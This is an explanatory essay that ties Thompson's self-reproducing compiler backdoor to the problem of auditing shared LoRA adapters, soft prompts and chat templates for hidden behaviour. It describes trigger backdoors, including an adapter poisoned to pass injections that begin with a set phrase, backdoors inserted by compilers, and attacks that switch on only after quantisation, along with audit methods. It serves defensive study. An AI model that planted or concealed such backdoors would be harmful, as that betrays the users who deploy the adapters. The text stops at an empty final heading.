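# Thompson's "Reflections on Trusting Trust" and the auditing of third-party adapters and prompts for hidden malicious behaviour

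## What shared adapters and prompts are, and what an audit must decide

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and continues it. How it does this depends on its weights, which are often billions of numbers. Few people who want a model for a particular job train one from scratch. They take a base model, a large pretrained model usually from a known publisher, and add to it a small module that someone else has made and put on a public website. The module may be an adapter, a soft prompt or a chat template. An audit is an attempt to learn, before anyone relies on the module, whether its maker has hidden harmful behaviour in it.

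In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson showed that a compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) can plant a backdoor that nobody can find by reading source code. Auditors of adapters and soft prompts don't even have source code to start from, because training produces only numbers.

### Weights, fine-tuning and LoRA

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes each layer as multiplying the incoming numbers by a matrix of weights, adding some constants and applying a simple fixed function. Training, rather than a person, sets the individual weights. It begins with some starting values and adjusts them over many steps until the network's answers on a set of examples are close to the right ones. The resulting file contains whatever the network has learned, but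 not as statements that a person could read.

Fine-tuning is further training, on fewer examples, that fits an existing model to a narrower job. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes enough memory to hold the whole model several times over, according to Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026). Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) avoids most of that memory use by leaving the base model unchanged and training a small set of added numbers. Hugging Face, which runs the Hub, the largest public site for sharing models, offers more than 40 PEFT techniques in its software, but low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is by far the most common. Hugging Face looked at 20,834 model cards (the pages that describe models on the Hub) that each mentioned exactly one PEFT technique, and LoRA was the technique in 98.4% of them.

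LoRA treats the weight matrices of a model one at a time. Let W₀ be a matrix in the base model with d rows and k columns, and let x be the list of numbers that arrives at it. Without an adapter the output is W₀x. With one, in the notation of Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, it becomes

y = W₀x + BAx

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training adjusts A and B and leaves W₀ alone. The product BA is the change to the matrix, ΔW. The number r, called the rank, is small, and all the economy of the method comes from that.

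A matrix of 4096 rows and 4096 columns, a usual size in models of seven or eight billion weights, contains 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B each contain 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so the adapter adds 131,072 numbers for this matrix, or 0.8% of 16.8 million. Their product, BA, can still alter all 16.8 million weights, but only in a restricted pattern, because A reduces the 4096 inputs to 16 numbers and B spreads those 16 over 4096 outputs.

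Adapters are small, but they have plenty of room for a secret. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters to memorise random text and found that they store 2 to 3.4 bits per trained number. At that rate, the 131,072 numbers for a single matrix could hold about 33 to 56 kilobytes, and an adapter usually changes many matrices. A secret phrase of two dozen characters takes under 200 bits as plain text. The comparison is rough, because memorising random text is a different task from learning to react to a phrase, but the estimated capacity for one matrix is more than a thousand times the size of the phrase.

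Having few numbers also keeps adapter files small, which is much of the reason people share them so freely. In an example from Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the adapter takes about 6 MB and the full model about 700 MB. A user downloads the adapter's weights and a short configuration file. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* explains that the loading software reads the base model's name from that file, loads that model and attaches the adapter. A user can also add BA to W₀ once and keep only the sum. The merged matrix has the same shape as the original, and anyone who later receives only the merged model has no separate adapter to inspect.

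People share soft prompts and chat templates in much the same way. A soft prompt is a learned sequence of vectors that software places before the user's text, and the vectors need not correspond to any words. A chat template is a short, readable script, shipped with a model file, that wraps every conversation before it reaches the model.

### Backdoors, and why accuracy tests miss them

A backdoor is behaviour planted by an attacker that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger is the word, phrase or condition that activates it. Sun and colleagues write a backdoored model as a function with two cases:

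f(x) = the normal output, if the input x does not contain the trigger

f(x) = the attacker's output, if it does

The early backdoor demonstrations used images. Gu and colleagues built a classifier of US street signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign whenever the stop sign had a particular sticker on it, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 1%. Text allows more kinds of trigger. In their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) list single words, long stretches of template text, topics, cues that carry over from one language to another, and even vectors that correspond to no text at all. They recommend thinking of a trigger as a kind of condition rather than one string. An auditor who searches for strange phrases will not find a backdoor that responds to a topic of conversation.

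Researchers describe a backdoored model by its clean accuracy and its attack success rate. Clean accuracy is its performance on ordinary inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, reports both for an adapter that detects prompt injections, which are texts written to hijack a language model. The attacker wants the adapter to classify injections as safe when they begin with a certain phrase. An adapter trained on clean data had a clean accuracy of 95.7% and an attack success rate of 1.7%. The second figure reflects ordinary error, since the adapter missed one of the 60 test injections when the phrase was added to the start of each. After Lelle added 25 poisoned examples to the training data, clean accuracy was again 95.7%, but the attack success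 rate was 100%.

Those two adapters had the same accuracy to a tenth of a percentage point, and an attacker will aim for such a match. In the set-up that Gu and colleagues describe, the user accepts a model only if it reaches a target accuracy on examples held back from training. The attacker knows this, and so trains the model both to reach the target and to respond to the trigger. The held-back examples are ordinary ones without the trigger, so the test exercises only the first case of the function above.

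A bigger test hardly helps. Suppose one ordinary input in a million contained the trigger by chance. A test of 10,000 inputs would then have about a 1% chance of including it. If it did, and the model were 95% accurate, the one wrong answer caused by the trigger would be among about 500 ordinary mistakes, and nobody would have reason to investigate it.

### A known base model and a stranger's adapter

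Most research on the subject assumes, fairly realistically, that users get the base model from an established organisation that can publish its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file. Anyone can recompute the hash after downloading, and a change to even one weight would give a different result. Lelle and *LoRAScan* (2026), which proposes a detector for backdoored adapters, therefore assume an attacker who cannot alter the base model. A matching hash shows that the user has the publisher's file, but not that the file is free of backdoors.

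The adapter has a hash too, but with nothing independent to check it against, the hash shows only that the download is what the stranger uploaded. The stranger had full control of the training data and procedure, could test the adapter before publishing it, and wrote its description. Sun and colleagues note that planting a backdoor through an adapter takes only consumer graphics cards, far less than tampering with a base model would.

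Makers normally don't release their training data, and documentation does little to make up for this. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, gathered data on 1.86 million models on the Hub and found that 67% had a model card. Cards also tended to get shorter and contain more automatically generated text as people built new models from older ones. These figures cover all kinds of models, so adapters alone could be documented better or worse. That difference matters less for an audit than one might expect, because a malicious maker can write an excellent model card.

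The number of such files has grown fast. Sun and colleagues reported that the Hub had more than 10,000 adapters in January 2024. By early 2026 there were "hundreds of thousands of LoRAs", according to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026). Public model repositories of all kinds grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, according to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives*. No one will examine hundreds of thousands of adapters by hand, so an audit of a whole hub has to run automatically and raise few false alarms.

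Even basic information about these files is often wrong. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) checked a random sample of 80 public LoRA adapters to see whether the declared base model exactly matched the model in use, and whether the total size of the change, computed from the products BA, was large enough to have an effect. Six passed both checks. The main problem was version mismatch with the base model, which affected 66% of the adapters that loaded. Among the adapters they considered for Llama 3.1, one made too small a change to have any effect, and another had been trained on Llama 3, which caused visible but meaningless changes in behaviour.

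None of this is evidence of malice, which makes backdoors harder to find. A hub full of careless uploads contains a lot of odd but innocent behaviour, so a test that flags anything unusual will flag many honest people. Aharon and colleagues call the two checks necessary but not sufficient, since an adapter can pass both and still have a backdoor.

### What the auditor can see, and what verdict follows

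"Audit" can mean quite different things, so judging a result requires knowing what the auditor had access to and what the auditor was trying to decide.

Sometimes the auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs, for instance when the adapter runs on someone else's server. Each output is good evidence about that one input, but there are too many possible inputs to test them all. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ different texts of only 20 tokens.

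Someone who has downloaded the adapter also has its weights and can run it at will. The weights of the adapter and the base model together determine the response to every input, including the trigger, but in practice nobody can work back from them to the condition that sets off the behaviour. Tests that use the weights look for statistical traces of it instead. These tests differ in what else they assume the auditor has. Sun and colleagues give their auditor only the adapter's weights, without training data, any hint of the trigger, or even the adapter's task. Lelle's auditor knows the claimed task, can run any input, and may have a trusted adapter for the same task to compare with. A success rate obtained with that much help is weak evidence of how well an auditor without it would do.

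Access to the training data is the rarest kind of access for public adapters. With it, an auditor could search directly for poisoned examples, but would also need proof that this was the data used to train the adapter.

Lelle wants an audit's verdict to be a risk score that is higher for poisoned adapters than for clean ones, and Sun and colleagues want a label, benign or backdoored. A company about to deploy an adapter would like something stronger, an assurance that it contains no backdoor. A report that a test found no backdoor is easy to mistake for this assurance, but it describes only the test's result, while the assurance covers every input that anyone might ever send.

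If an auditor puts some phrase in front of a hundred known attacks and the filter lets them all through, the auditor has proved that there is a backdoor and can demonstrate it to anyone. No number of tests that find nothing can prove that there isn't one. A high score from a statistical detector is grounds for suspicion, but it may be a false positive.

How much a clean result should reassure a user depends on how much the test misses. Lelle tested adapters by running them on a set of probe phrases. When the probes had no wording in common with the trigger, the test still caught 83 to 87% of the poisoned adapters and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones, so 13 to 17% of the poisoned adapters passed. Suppose 1% of the adapters on a hub have a backdoor (nobody knows the true share) and a test catches 85% of those with no false alarms. Out of 10,000 adapters, 100 have a backdoor. The test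 flags 85 of them and passes the other 15 along with the 9,900 clean ones. An adapter that passes therefore has about a 0.15% chance of having a backdoor, down from 1% before the test.

That is worth having, but the calculation assumes the 85% detection rate holds. Lelle measured that rate on 34 adapters made for the study, and the poisoned ones came from ordinary training on poisoned data, without any attempt to evade the test. An adaptive attacker, who knows the test and can run it privately, can keep adjusting an adapter until it passes. The detection rate against such an attacker could be as low as zero, in which case passing the test would not reduce the user's risk.

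## Thompson's compiler backdoor and what it proved

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a language such as C that people can read. A processor can't run this text directly, so a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of numeric instructions for one kind of machine. A reviewer checking whether a program is safe usually reads its source code and assumes that the binary does the same thing. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, calls a binary corrupted if it does not always behave as its supposed source code specifies.

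A compiler is a program with its own source code and binary. At Bell Labs in the 1970s, programmers wrote the C compiler in C, so they needed an existing C compiler to build the next one. Ken Thompson, who created the Unix operating system there with Dennis Ritchie, lectured on this dependence when he received the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, in October 1983.

### The three stages of the lecture

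Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, begins with a student puzzle: write a program that prints its own source code. It looks impossible, because a program that contained a copy of its text would also have to contain a copy of that copy, and so on. The solution is to store the text once and use it twice. The same trick works in English:

Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

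Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the instruction itself. Thompson points out that a self-reproducing program can contain any amount of extra material and will copy that too.

His next stage concerns how a compiler handles special characters. C programmers type \n for a new line, which the machine stores as the number 10. The compiler therefore has to replace \n with 10, but its source code need not contain a 10. It can have a line that means "where the text has \n, put the value of \n". This seemingly circular line works because the older compiler that translates it already has the 10 in its binary.

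Suppose a programmer wants to add \v, for a vertical tab, whose character code is 11. The old compiler rejects source code that uses \v, so the programmer writes 11 in the compiler's source, compiles it, installs the result as the official compiler, and then changes the 11 to \v. From then on the source doesn't contain the number, and each new compiler gets it from the binary of the one before. Thompson called this as close to a "learning" program as he had seen. The change is innocent, but if the programmer had typed 12 by mistake, the final source would look exactly the same and every later compiler would have the error.

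In the last stage, Thompson put a backdoor in the compiler instead of the 11. He changed the compiler to look for two patterns in the source code it compiled. One pattern matched the Unix login program, which checks users' passwords. When the compiler found it, it added code that made login accept a password Thompson chose as well as the correct one. Anyone who read the compiler's source would soon have noticed this rule, so Thompson added another, which matched the source of the compiler itself and inserted both rules into the new binary. He needed the self-reproducing program for this because the inserted code had to include the code that does the inserting.

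Thompson compiled the altered source once, installed the binary, and deleted both rules from the source. Every compiler later built from the clean source with that binary still contained the rules and put the backdoor in every login program it compiled.

### The 1974 review and the 1975 code

Thompson got the idea from a US Air Force security review of Multics, an operating system that influenced Unix. In that review, *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis*, Karger and Schell (1974) considered attackers who alter an operating system's binaries directly. Such a change is invisible in the source code, but it disappears when the owner recompiles the system. Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later* that the Pentagon's contract for Multics required the manufacturer, Honeywell, to deliver source code so that the Air Force could recompile it.

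The 1974 review also described a way to defeat the remedy. Most of the core of Multics was written in the language PL/I, and so was the PL/I compiler. An attacker could alter the compiler to insert a trap door (an older term for a backdoor) whenever it compiled part of the core, and to preserve the alteration whenever it compiled itself. Karger and Schell thought this quite practical. They estimated that it would cost perhaps five times as much as their simpler attacks, and added that a foreign agent would consider even several hundred times the cost of those attacks nominal.

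Thompson built a working version of the backdoor for C. In his lecture, he credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document" because he could no longer find the reference. Karger and Schell later sent him a copy of the document, which was their own report.

He also kept the code, and in 2023 he sent it to Russ Cox, a developer of the Go programming language, who was the first person to ask for it. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, dates it to June 1975 at the latest, based on the file timestamps. The code consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script that prepares them. It examines each line of source text as the compiler reads it. When a line matches a fixed phrase, the code adds text to the end of it, and the compiler then translates the altered text as usual.

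Cox ran all this on an emulated Unix system of the period, and compiled the compiler in several combinations:

| Compiler used | Source code it compiled | Size of the new compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 10,724 bytes |
| Clean | With the planted code | 12,918 bytes |
| Backdoored | Clean | 12,918 bytes |

The last row shows the attack working, since the source is clean but the result has the backdoor. Cox then installed the backdoored compiler, rebuilt the compiler and the login program from clean source, and logged in to the administrator's account with the planted password.

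In *Joy of reproduction*, a message he posted before the lecture, Ritchie (1982) wrote of the "considerable labor" of producing a working example. Cox at first could not believe how small the change was. Both can be right, because working out the method was hard, but someone who already knows how to make a program print itself needs only about a hundred lines.

### How the compiler gave itself away

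Thompson let one other group at Bell Labs, the Programmer's Workbench (PWB) group, take the backdoored compiler without telling them what was in it. PWB was developing its own version of Unix. According to *Joy of Reproduction* (Mashey, 1982), by PWB member John Mashey, Ritchie was adding features to C so often that an old compiler usually couldn't compile the source code of the newest one, so other groups had to take the source and the binary together. PWB therefore had clean source code, but could compile it only with the backdoored binary that came with it.

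The compiler's binary then began to grow by one byte each time PWB recompiled it, according to Thompson (2021) in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, a discussion on a mailing list about Unix history. This was odd, because compiling the same source repeatedly should soon produce identical files. Thompson wrote that the extra byte was his own bug. Cox suspects that the planted code added a spare zero to its stored copy of itself with each compilation. The faulty version is lost, and the surviving one stays at 12,918 bytes.

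Mashey remembers a different clue. A binary normally lists the names of its functions (the named pieces that make up a program), and someone in his group noticed a name in the compiler's list that wasn't in the source. Mashey thought PWB would never have found the backdoor if Thompson hadn't been "lazy" and put the extra code in its own function. He also doubted that anyone would have understood it if Thompson hadn't left his files lying around on the research group's machine. The two accounts may well describe the same discovery. Linderman (2021), replying to Thompson on the mailing list, recalled that a colleague, Larry Wehr, had listed the function names, possibly because of the extra byte.

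The participants disagree about how the backdoor ended. Thompson says PWB experimented with the compiler until they broke its self-reproduction, and he isn't sure they ever realised what was going on. Ritchie wrote that the backdoor lasted for several months, until somebody copied a compiler binary from another system. In an oral history for the Computer History Museum, Mashey (2018) says he logged in to Thompson's machine and found the code there. Mashey belonged to the group that received the compiler, and he gave much the same account twice, 36 years apart, so Wheeler's statement that nobody detected the attack is probably wrong.

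All the clues in these stories came from carelessness, which auditors can't plan around. A more careful attacker would have fixed the bug, removed the function's name and deleted the files. A trap door in Multics was also found by luck. Karger and Schell had planted it as a harmless test of whether anyone would notice, and Honeywell unknowingly distributed it to the Pentagon. It came to light about a year after their report, during a security audit at General Motors, because it returned a peculiar error.

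### The argument and its four parts

Thompson's reasoning comes down to a short argument:

1. A computer runs a program's binary, not its source code.
2. A compiler can put behaviour into a binary that is absent from the source code.
3. A compiler's own binary comes from an earlier compiler, which can have put such behaviour there, including the ability to pass it on.
4. So a program can have a backdoor even when its source code and the compiler's source code are both clean.

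It follows that no amount of reading source code can show that a program has no backdoor. The argument is valid, and the 1975 code shows that its premises are true, because it does what they describe. But Thompson's backdoor combined four properties that can occur separately, and a check that fails against one of them may work against another.

The source code people inspected did not match the program the machine ran. That mismatch alone is enough to defeat a review of source code, and someone could also have created it without tampering with the compiler, by editing the login binary by hand.

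Thompson's compiler translated every program correctly except login and itself, and the altered login still worked normally for anyone who typed an ordinary password. A tester could have compiled thousands of other programs without seeing anything wrong. For the same reason, ordinary tests miss backdoored adapters that match the accuracy of clean ones on inputs without the trigger.

Recompiling the system didn't remove the backdoor, because it copied itself into each new compiler. This also made it rather fragile, since it depended on an unbroken line of compilers, each built by the one before. In Ritchie's account, a single clean binary from another machine was enough to end it. The backdoor also depended on the compiler's source staying much the same. The planted code had to find three exact phrases in that source before it could copy itself, and a programmer who happened to reword any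 of them would have stopped it.

Finally, an attacker can corrupt the tools people use for inspection. Thompson said he could have chosen any program that handles other programs, such as an assembler or a loader, or even the microcode inside the hardware. His compiler code contains a modest example of such corruption. It switched itself off whenever programmers asked the compiler to show them the text it had prepared for translation, so the text looked clean.

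Thompson's lecture never mentions a disassembler, the tool that turns a binary back into readable instructions, and the code that Cox published has rules only for login and the compiler. Wheeler later wrote that Thompson had subverted the disassembler too, and Schneier (2006) repeats the story in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*. The tool that listed function names for PWB can't have been corrupted, because its list included the suspicious name. An attacker could corrupt inspection tools, but the 1975 episode is only weak evidence of how well that works. The attacker would have to do extra work for every tool that an auditor might use, and guess in advance which tools those were.

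### What the demonstration proves

Thompson's own moral was broader than his argument: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

Hardly anyone could meet that standard. Writing your own login program wouldn't be enough, because you would still compile it with somebody else's compiler. You would also have to write the compiler, the assembler and the loader, and then build the hardware. A home-made login program would probably have escaped the 1975 backdoor, which looked for one particular phrase of 21 characters, but only because Thompson hadn't seen the program. An attacker who had seen it could have added another rule to match it.

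The subtitle of the lecture suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. Most people decide what to install this way, and it is sensible up to a point. But it did not help PWB detect the backdoor, because PWB got its compiler from respected colleagues at the same company, one of whom had planted the backdoor. Thompson acknowledged the problem when he warned his audience about companies that employ people like him. Someone who downloads an adapter from a stranger has even less basis for trusting its author.

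Many people believed that a program with clean source code must be clean, and Thompson's demonstration refuted them with a single counterexample. Showing that every possible check would fail takes much more, and Thompson didn't attempt it. He claimed only that detection would be difficult, saying that bugs at lower levels would be "harder and harder to detect" and that a good one in microcode would be "almost impossible" to detect. Even so, it became common to read him as having shown that no check could work. Schneier wrote that "everyone knows that there's no defense" when introducing a defence that Wheeler had just published. Doug McIlroy, a colleague of Thompson's at Bell Labs, never accepted this reading. "Of course it can be discovered if you look for it," McIlroy (2021) wrote in the mailing-list discussion, and he was impressed that PWB had found the backdoor without looking.

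One way to look for a backdoor is to compare binaries. Two identical files behave identically on the same machine, so a backdoored compiler must differ from a clean compiler built from the same source. In Cox's run, the backdoored file is 2,194 bytes longer than the clean one, making it about a fifth larger. A cleverer attacker might have hidden the size difference by trimming other code, but could not have made the files match byte for byte and kept the backdoor. An auditor with a clean C compiler could have compiled the same source and compared the results. The difference would have shown up at once, even if the auditor didn't know that login was the target and had never guessed the password.

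PWB couldn't easily have done this, since the only compiler it had for the new source was the suspect one. The comparison requires a clean reference, a computer and a comparison tool that the attacker hasn't tampered with. Binaries can also differ for innocent reasons. When Cox compared two generations of the backdoored compiler, six bytes differed, only because the compiler had stored the source file's name in the binary. Another round of compiling removed the difference.

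With a compiler from a different maker, the problem is much worse, because even two untampered compilers will turn the same source into very different binaries. Wheeler points out that checking whether two binaries are identical is extremely easy, but no general method can decide whether two different binaries do the same thing. Much of the later work on Thompson's problem, including reproducible builds and Wheeler's own double compilation, arranges compilation so that checking for identical binaries is enough. According to Karger and Schell, the US government's security standard for its highest class of systems instead required developers to build new versions from source with a compiler under strict configuration control, which protects successive versions of the compiler from tampering.

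Even a perfect match shows only that the binary corresponds to its source code. The source might still contain a visible backdoor, so someone has to read it. An auditor of Thompson's compiler could do both checks because the compiler had source code that a person could understand.

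## Backdoors added by the software and base model beneath a clean file

Developers usually write a neural network in a programming library such as PyTorch, and a machine-learning compiler turns it into machine code for a particular phone, server or graphics card. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) applied the attack from Thompson's lecture to this newer kind of compiler. They altered TVM, a widely used one, so that it inserted a backdoor while compiling a network. The training data, weights and architecture (the layout of the network's layers) were all clean, so reviewing them would not have revealed the backdoor.

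The backdoor worked on every triggered input and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary ones. Testing would have been very unlikely to find it, and the text trigger never occurs in Wikipedia. An auditor who knew that trigger's general form could try all of the roughly five million possibilities on a small model, but the image trigger had 2³⁰⁰ possibilities. Retraining the network would not help, because the owner would then compile it with the same compiler.

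Unlike Thompson's backdoor, ImpNet does not copy itself into new versions of the compiler. How easy it is to find depends on how it reached the user. If an attacker contributes the malicious code to an honest compiler project, a careful reader can find it in the source, although automated checkers would miss it because it contains no ordinary bug. A user who downloads a ready-made compiler or an already compiled network has only a binary to examine.

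Clifford and colleagues tried this on a text classifier, using Ghidra, a tool that reconstructs readable code from binaries. The backdoor added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function and called three new functions with revealing names. As at Bell Labs, a more careful attacker could have removed those names. Clifford and colleagues conclude that finding such a backdoor in machine code is intractable in general unless the auditor already knows the attack. That seems right for an auditor who has only the suspect binary. An auditor who also has a clean copy of the compiler could compare binaries, as with Thompson's backdoor, provided the compiler produces the same output each time.

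### Which inspections could find which backdoor

Clifford and colleagues list 24 places where a backdoor can enter a network and 24 things an auditor can inspect. The table groups the main ones.

| Where the backdoor enters | Where an auditor could find it | What still looks clean |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The data, the trained weights | The architecture, the compiler |
| The order in which training uses the data | The batches as training receives them, the trained weights | The data as collected |
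| Architecture | The code that defines the network, the exported network | The training data |
| Weights, edited after training | The final weights | The data, the architecture, the training records |
| Quantisation | The quantised weights and their behaviour | The behaviour of the original model |
| Compilation | The compiler, the machine code it produces | The data, the architecture, the weights |
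| Runtime software, operating system or hardware | The machine that runs the model | Every file the user downloaded |

Someone may look at the evidence listed in the middle column and still fail to recognise it. Nobody can read a backdoor in the weights, but reviewers also miss backdoors in architectures, which people can read. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, cite a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an extra component in a network's architecture. They also describe an experiment in which researchers reset all the weights of backdoored image classifiers and retrained them on clean data. Afterwards, a backdoor in the architecture still worked on 96.2% of triggered inputs, while the success rate of one stored in the weights fell below 2%.

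Childress and colleagues suggest keeping a record of the intended design and using software to compare the exported network with it. This takes little effort and finds an added branch even if a human reviewer would overlook it, but it can miss malicious logic spread thinly over many layers. An ordinary LoRA file contains matrices and a few settings, so an architectural backdoor is more likely to arrive with the base model or with the software that exports or loads it.

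### Honest compilers also change a network

A compiler nobody has tampered with can also alter a network. Compilers reorder sums to save time, and because computers round the results of arithmetic, the order can change the total. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes several standards for a compiled network. The strictest requires the same scores as the original on every possible input, and a weaker one requires only the same final answers. In practice, developers check that the answers agree on a sample of inputs.

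Three widely used compilers passed that last check on 100 random inputs per network, although the scores always differed slightly, by around a millionth at most. Chen and colleagues then searched for images that would get a different answer after compilation, using 100 of the most downloaded models on the Hub, and found them for 31 models. They call these images natural triggers, which is a loose use of the term, because nobody planted them and the search deliberately looked for images on which the model's top two answers were nearly tied. More worryingly, they also showed that an attacker can build a network whose backdoor works only after an ordinary compiler has processed it. Fine-tuning the network reduced the attack's success without eliminating it. Existing tools for verifying these compilers don't help much, because they look for logic errors rather than rounding differences.

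### One adapter on two versions of the base

An adapter has no behaviour of its own, so it depends on what lies beneath it even more than a complete network does. The product BA has an effect only when the software adds it to a particular W₀, and the W₀ that a company runs is often not the one that the publisher released. Many users quantise the base model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. The simplest method rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of a step size s. At 4 bits per weight, only 16 values are available.

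Suppose one row of W₀ computes a score for a content filter, which treats a text as safe if the score is positive and unsafe if negative. The row is (0.9, −0.6), the adapter's change BA is (−0.3, −0.1), and a harmful text is represented by x = (1, 1). Quantising the row with a step size of 0.5 rounds it to (1.0, −0.5).

| | Original base | Quantised base |
|---|---|---|
| Base alone | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 (safe) | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 (safe) |
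| Effect of the adapter, BAx | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Base with adapter | −0.1 (unsafe) | 0.1 (safe) |

The base alone gets this text wrong at both precisions. The adapter corrects the mistake on the original base but narrowly fails to on the quantised one, even though its contribution is the same. In a real model the differences are smaller, but there are billions of weights, and each layer passes its errors on to the next.

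Shifts like this happen without an attacker. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, tested a published adapter that classifies the sentiment of financial texts. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 95.6 out of 100 on the original base to 78.7 after a common kind of 4-bit quantisation. They also showed that an attacker can make an adapter that behaves well on the full-precision base but badly once the user quantises that base.

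Checking the publisher's hash doesn't protect against such an attack, because the base model is genuine and quantising it produces a different file with a different hash.

### Testing the adapter on the base that will run it

As a defence, Li and colleagues propose testing the adapter on the exact quantised base that the company will deploy, and comparing its decisions with known correct answers. The company has an advantage because it knows how it will quantise the model, whereas the attacker has to guess.

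The auditor first collects test inputs for the adapter's advertised task and records which answers are acceptable for each. Some tasks allow several. The auditor also divides the inputs into groups, usually by correct answer, and sets a tolerance for each group. The adapter then processes every input twice, once on the full-precision base and once on the quantised base, with the same prompts and no randomness in the choice of words. An answer that is missing or unreadable counts as wrong. For each group c, the auditor computes

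H = (inputs answered acceptably at full precision but not after quantisation) / (all inputs in the group)

and rejects the adapter if H exceeds the tolerance in any group. An input that goes from wrong to right does not offset one that goes from right to wrong.

The groups matter because an attacker may want to corrupt only one kind of decision. Suppose an adapter chooses between eight software functions, the auditor has 60 inputs for each, and quantisation causes new errors on 45 of the 60 inputs for one function. Overall accuracy falls by 45/480, or about 9 percentage points, which the auditor might mistake for ordinary quantisation damage, but H is 75% in the affected group.

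Li and colleagues ran the audit on adapters for content moderation, financial sentiment and function selection, each on a different base model, with five quantisation methods. They repeated it with 100 batches of test inputs, using 60 inputs per group. The audit rejected the malicious adapter in every batch for 14 of the 15 combinations of task and method, and in 99% of batches for the other. It never rejected the harmless adapter in 13 combinations, and rejected it in 4% and 1% of batches in the remaining two.

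These are excellent results, but the rates come from repeated tests of one malicious and one harmless adapter per task. They show that the outcome hardly depends on the choice of test inputs, but not how often the audit would wrongly reject other people's adapters. The tolerances were also generous. For moderation the limit was 12.5%, so eight new errors out of 60 led to rejection. For the other two tasks it was 50%, so an adapter that spoiled half the decisions in a group would have passed. A stricter limit would reject harmless adapters more often, given how much quantisation alone can disturb them.

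The audit works because this attack causes errors on ordinary inputs like those in a labelled test set. The auditor does not need to know the attacker's target, have a trusted adapter for comparison or see the model's internal scores. A backdoor triggered only by a secret phrase would pass the audit, because it would cause no new errors on the same test set.

A company that rejects an adapter can also try to repair it. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the malicious adapters on the quantised base with at most 256 trusted examples per task. Average attack success fell to 5.9% for moderation and below 1% for the other two tasks. The harmless moderation adapter made the same error about 8% of the time, so the repair left no measurable effect of the attack. The company has to repeat the repair for each way of quantising the base.

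### What an audit has to fix in advance

The version of the base model, like precision, can change between the audit and everyday use. Apple gave developers separate adapter-training software for each range of operating system versions because each range had its own base model. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a discussion on Apple's developer forum, a developer notes that every change of base model meant retraining the adapter. The reply was that Apple would no longer support adapters as of version 27.

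Nobody enforces such a match on public hubs. The Llama 3 adapter that Aharon and colleagues found among their candidates for Llama 3.1 correctly listed Llama 3 as its base in its configuration file, but its page described it as compatible with Llama 3.1. They compared the model's output with and without the adapter on ten short prompts, and the differences closely resembled those caused by legitimate adapters. But when they merged it with four sound adapters, the model's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 61.5% to 38.1%. Checking the base listed in the configuration file would have caught this mistake, but it wouldn't catch a deliberate lie, because the adapter's maker writes that entry.

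Merging adapters can lower performance even when every adapter matches the base model. Adding the four sound adapters together at full strength reduced the mathematics score from 70.7% to 60.3% and a programming score from 62.8% to 44.5%. With each adapter at half strength, the mathematics score was 70.5%. Separate tests of the four adapters are therefore weak evidence of how they perform when merged, and an auditor has to test the merged model at the strengths its users will apply.

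The software that runs a model can also change its behaviour. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same weights with the same prompts and settings on six inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate text. One model scored 78.5% on school mathematics with the reference engine and 61.9% with Ollama, an engine popular on home computers. Its vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat safety training varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. That model was an extreme case; three of the other four varied by less than half a point on the mathematics test. Pape and colleagues trace the differences partly to default settings, which a user can correct, and partly to rounding.

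Rounding also makes it harder to check an old audit. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes how a model's output can change with numerical precision even when the software always picks the most likely next word. It offers a method that reduces these differences but doesn't eliminate them. Someone who repeats an audit at another precision and gets different text has therefore not necessarily found a fault.

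An auditor should therefore settle the whole configuration before testing and record it with the verdict. The record should include hashes of the base, the quantised base and the adapter, the quantisation method and settings, any other adapters and their strengths, and the versions and settings of the compiler and engine. If any of these changes, the verdict no longer applies and the company has to repeat the test.

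### A base model with its own backdoor

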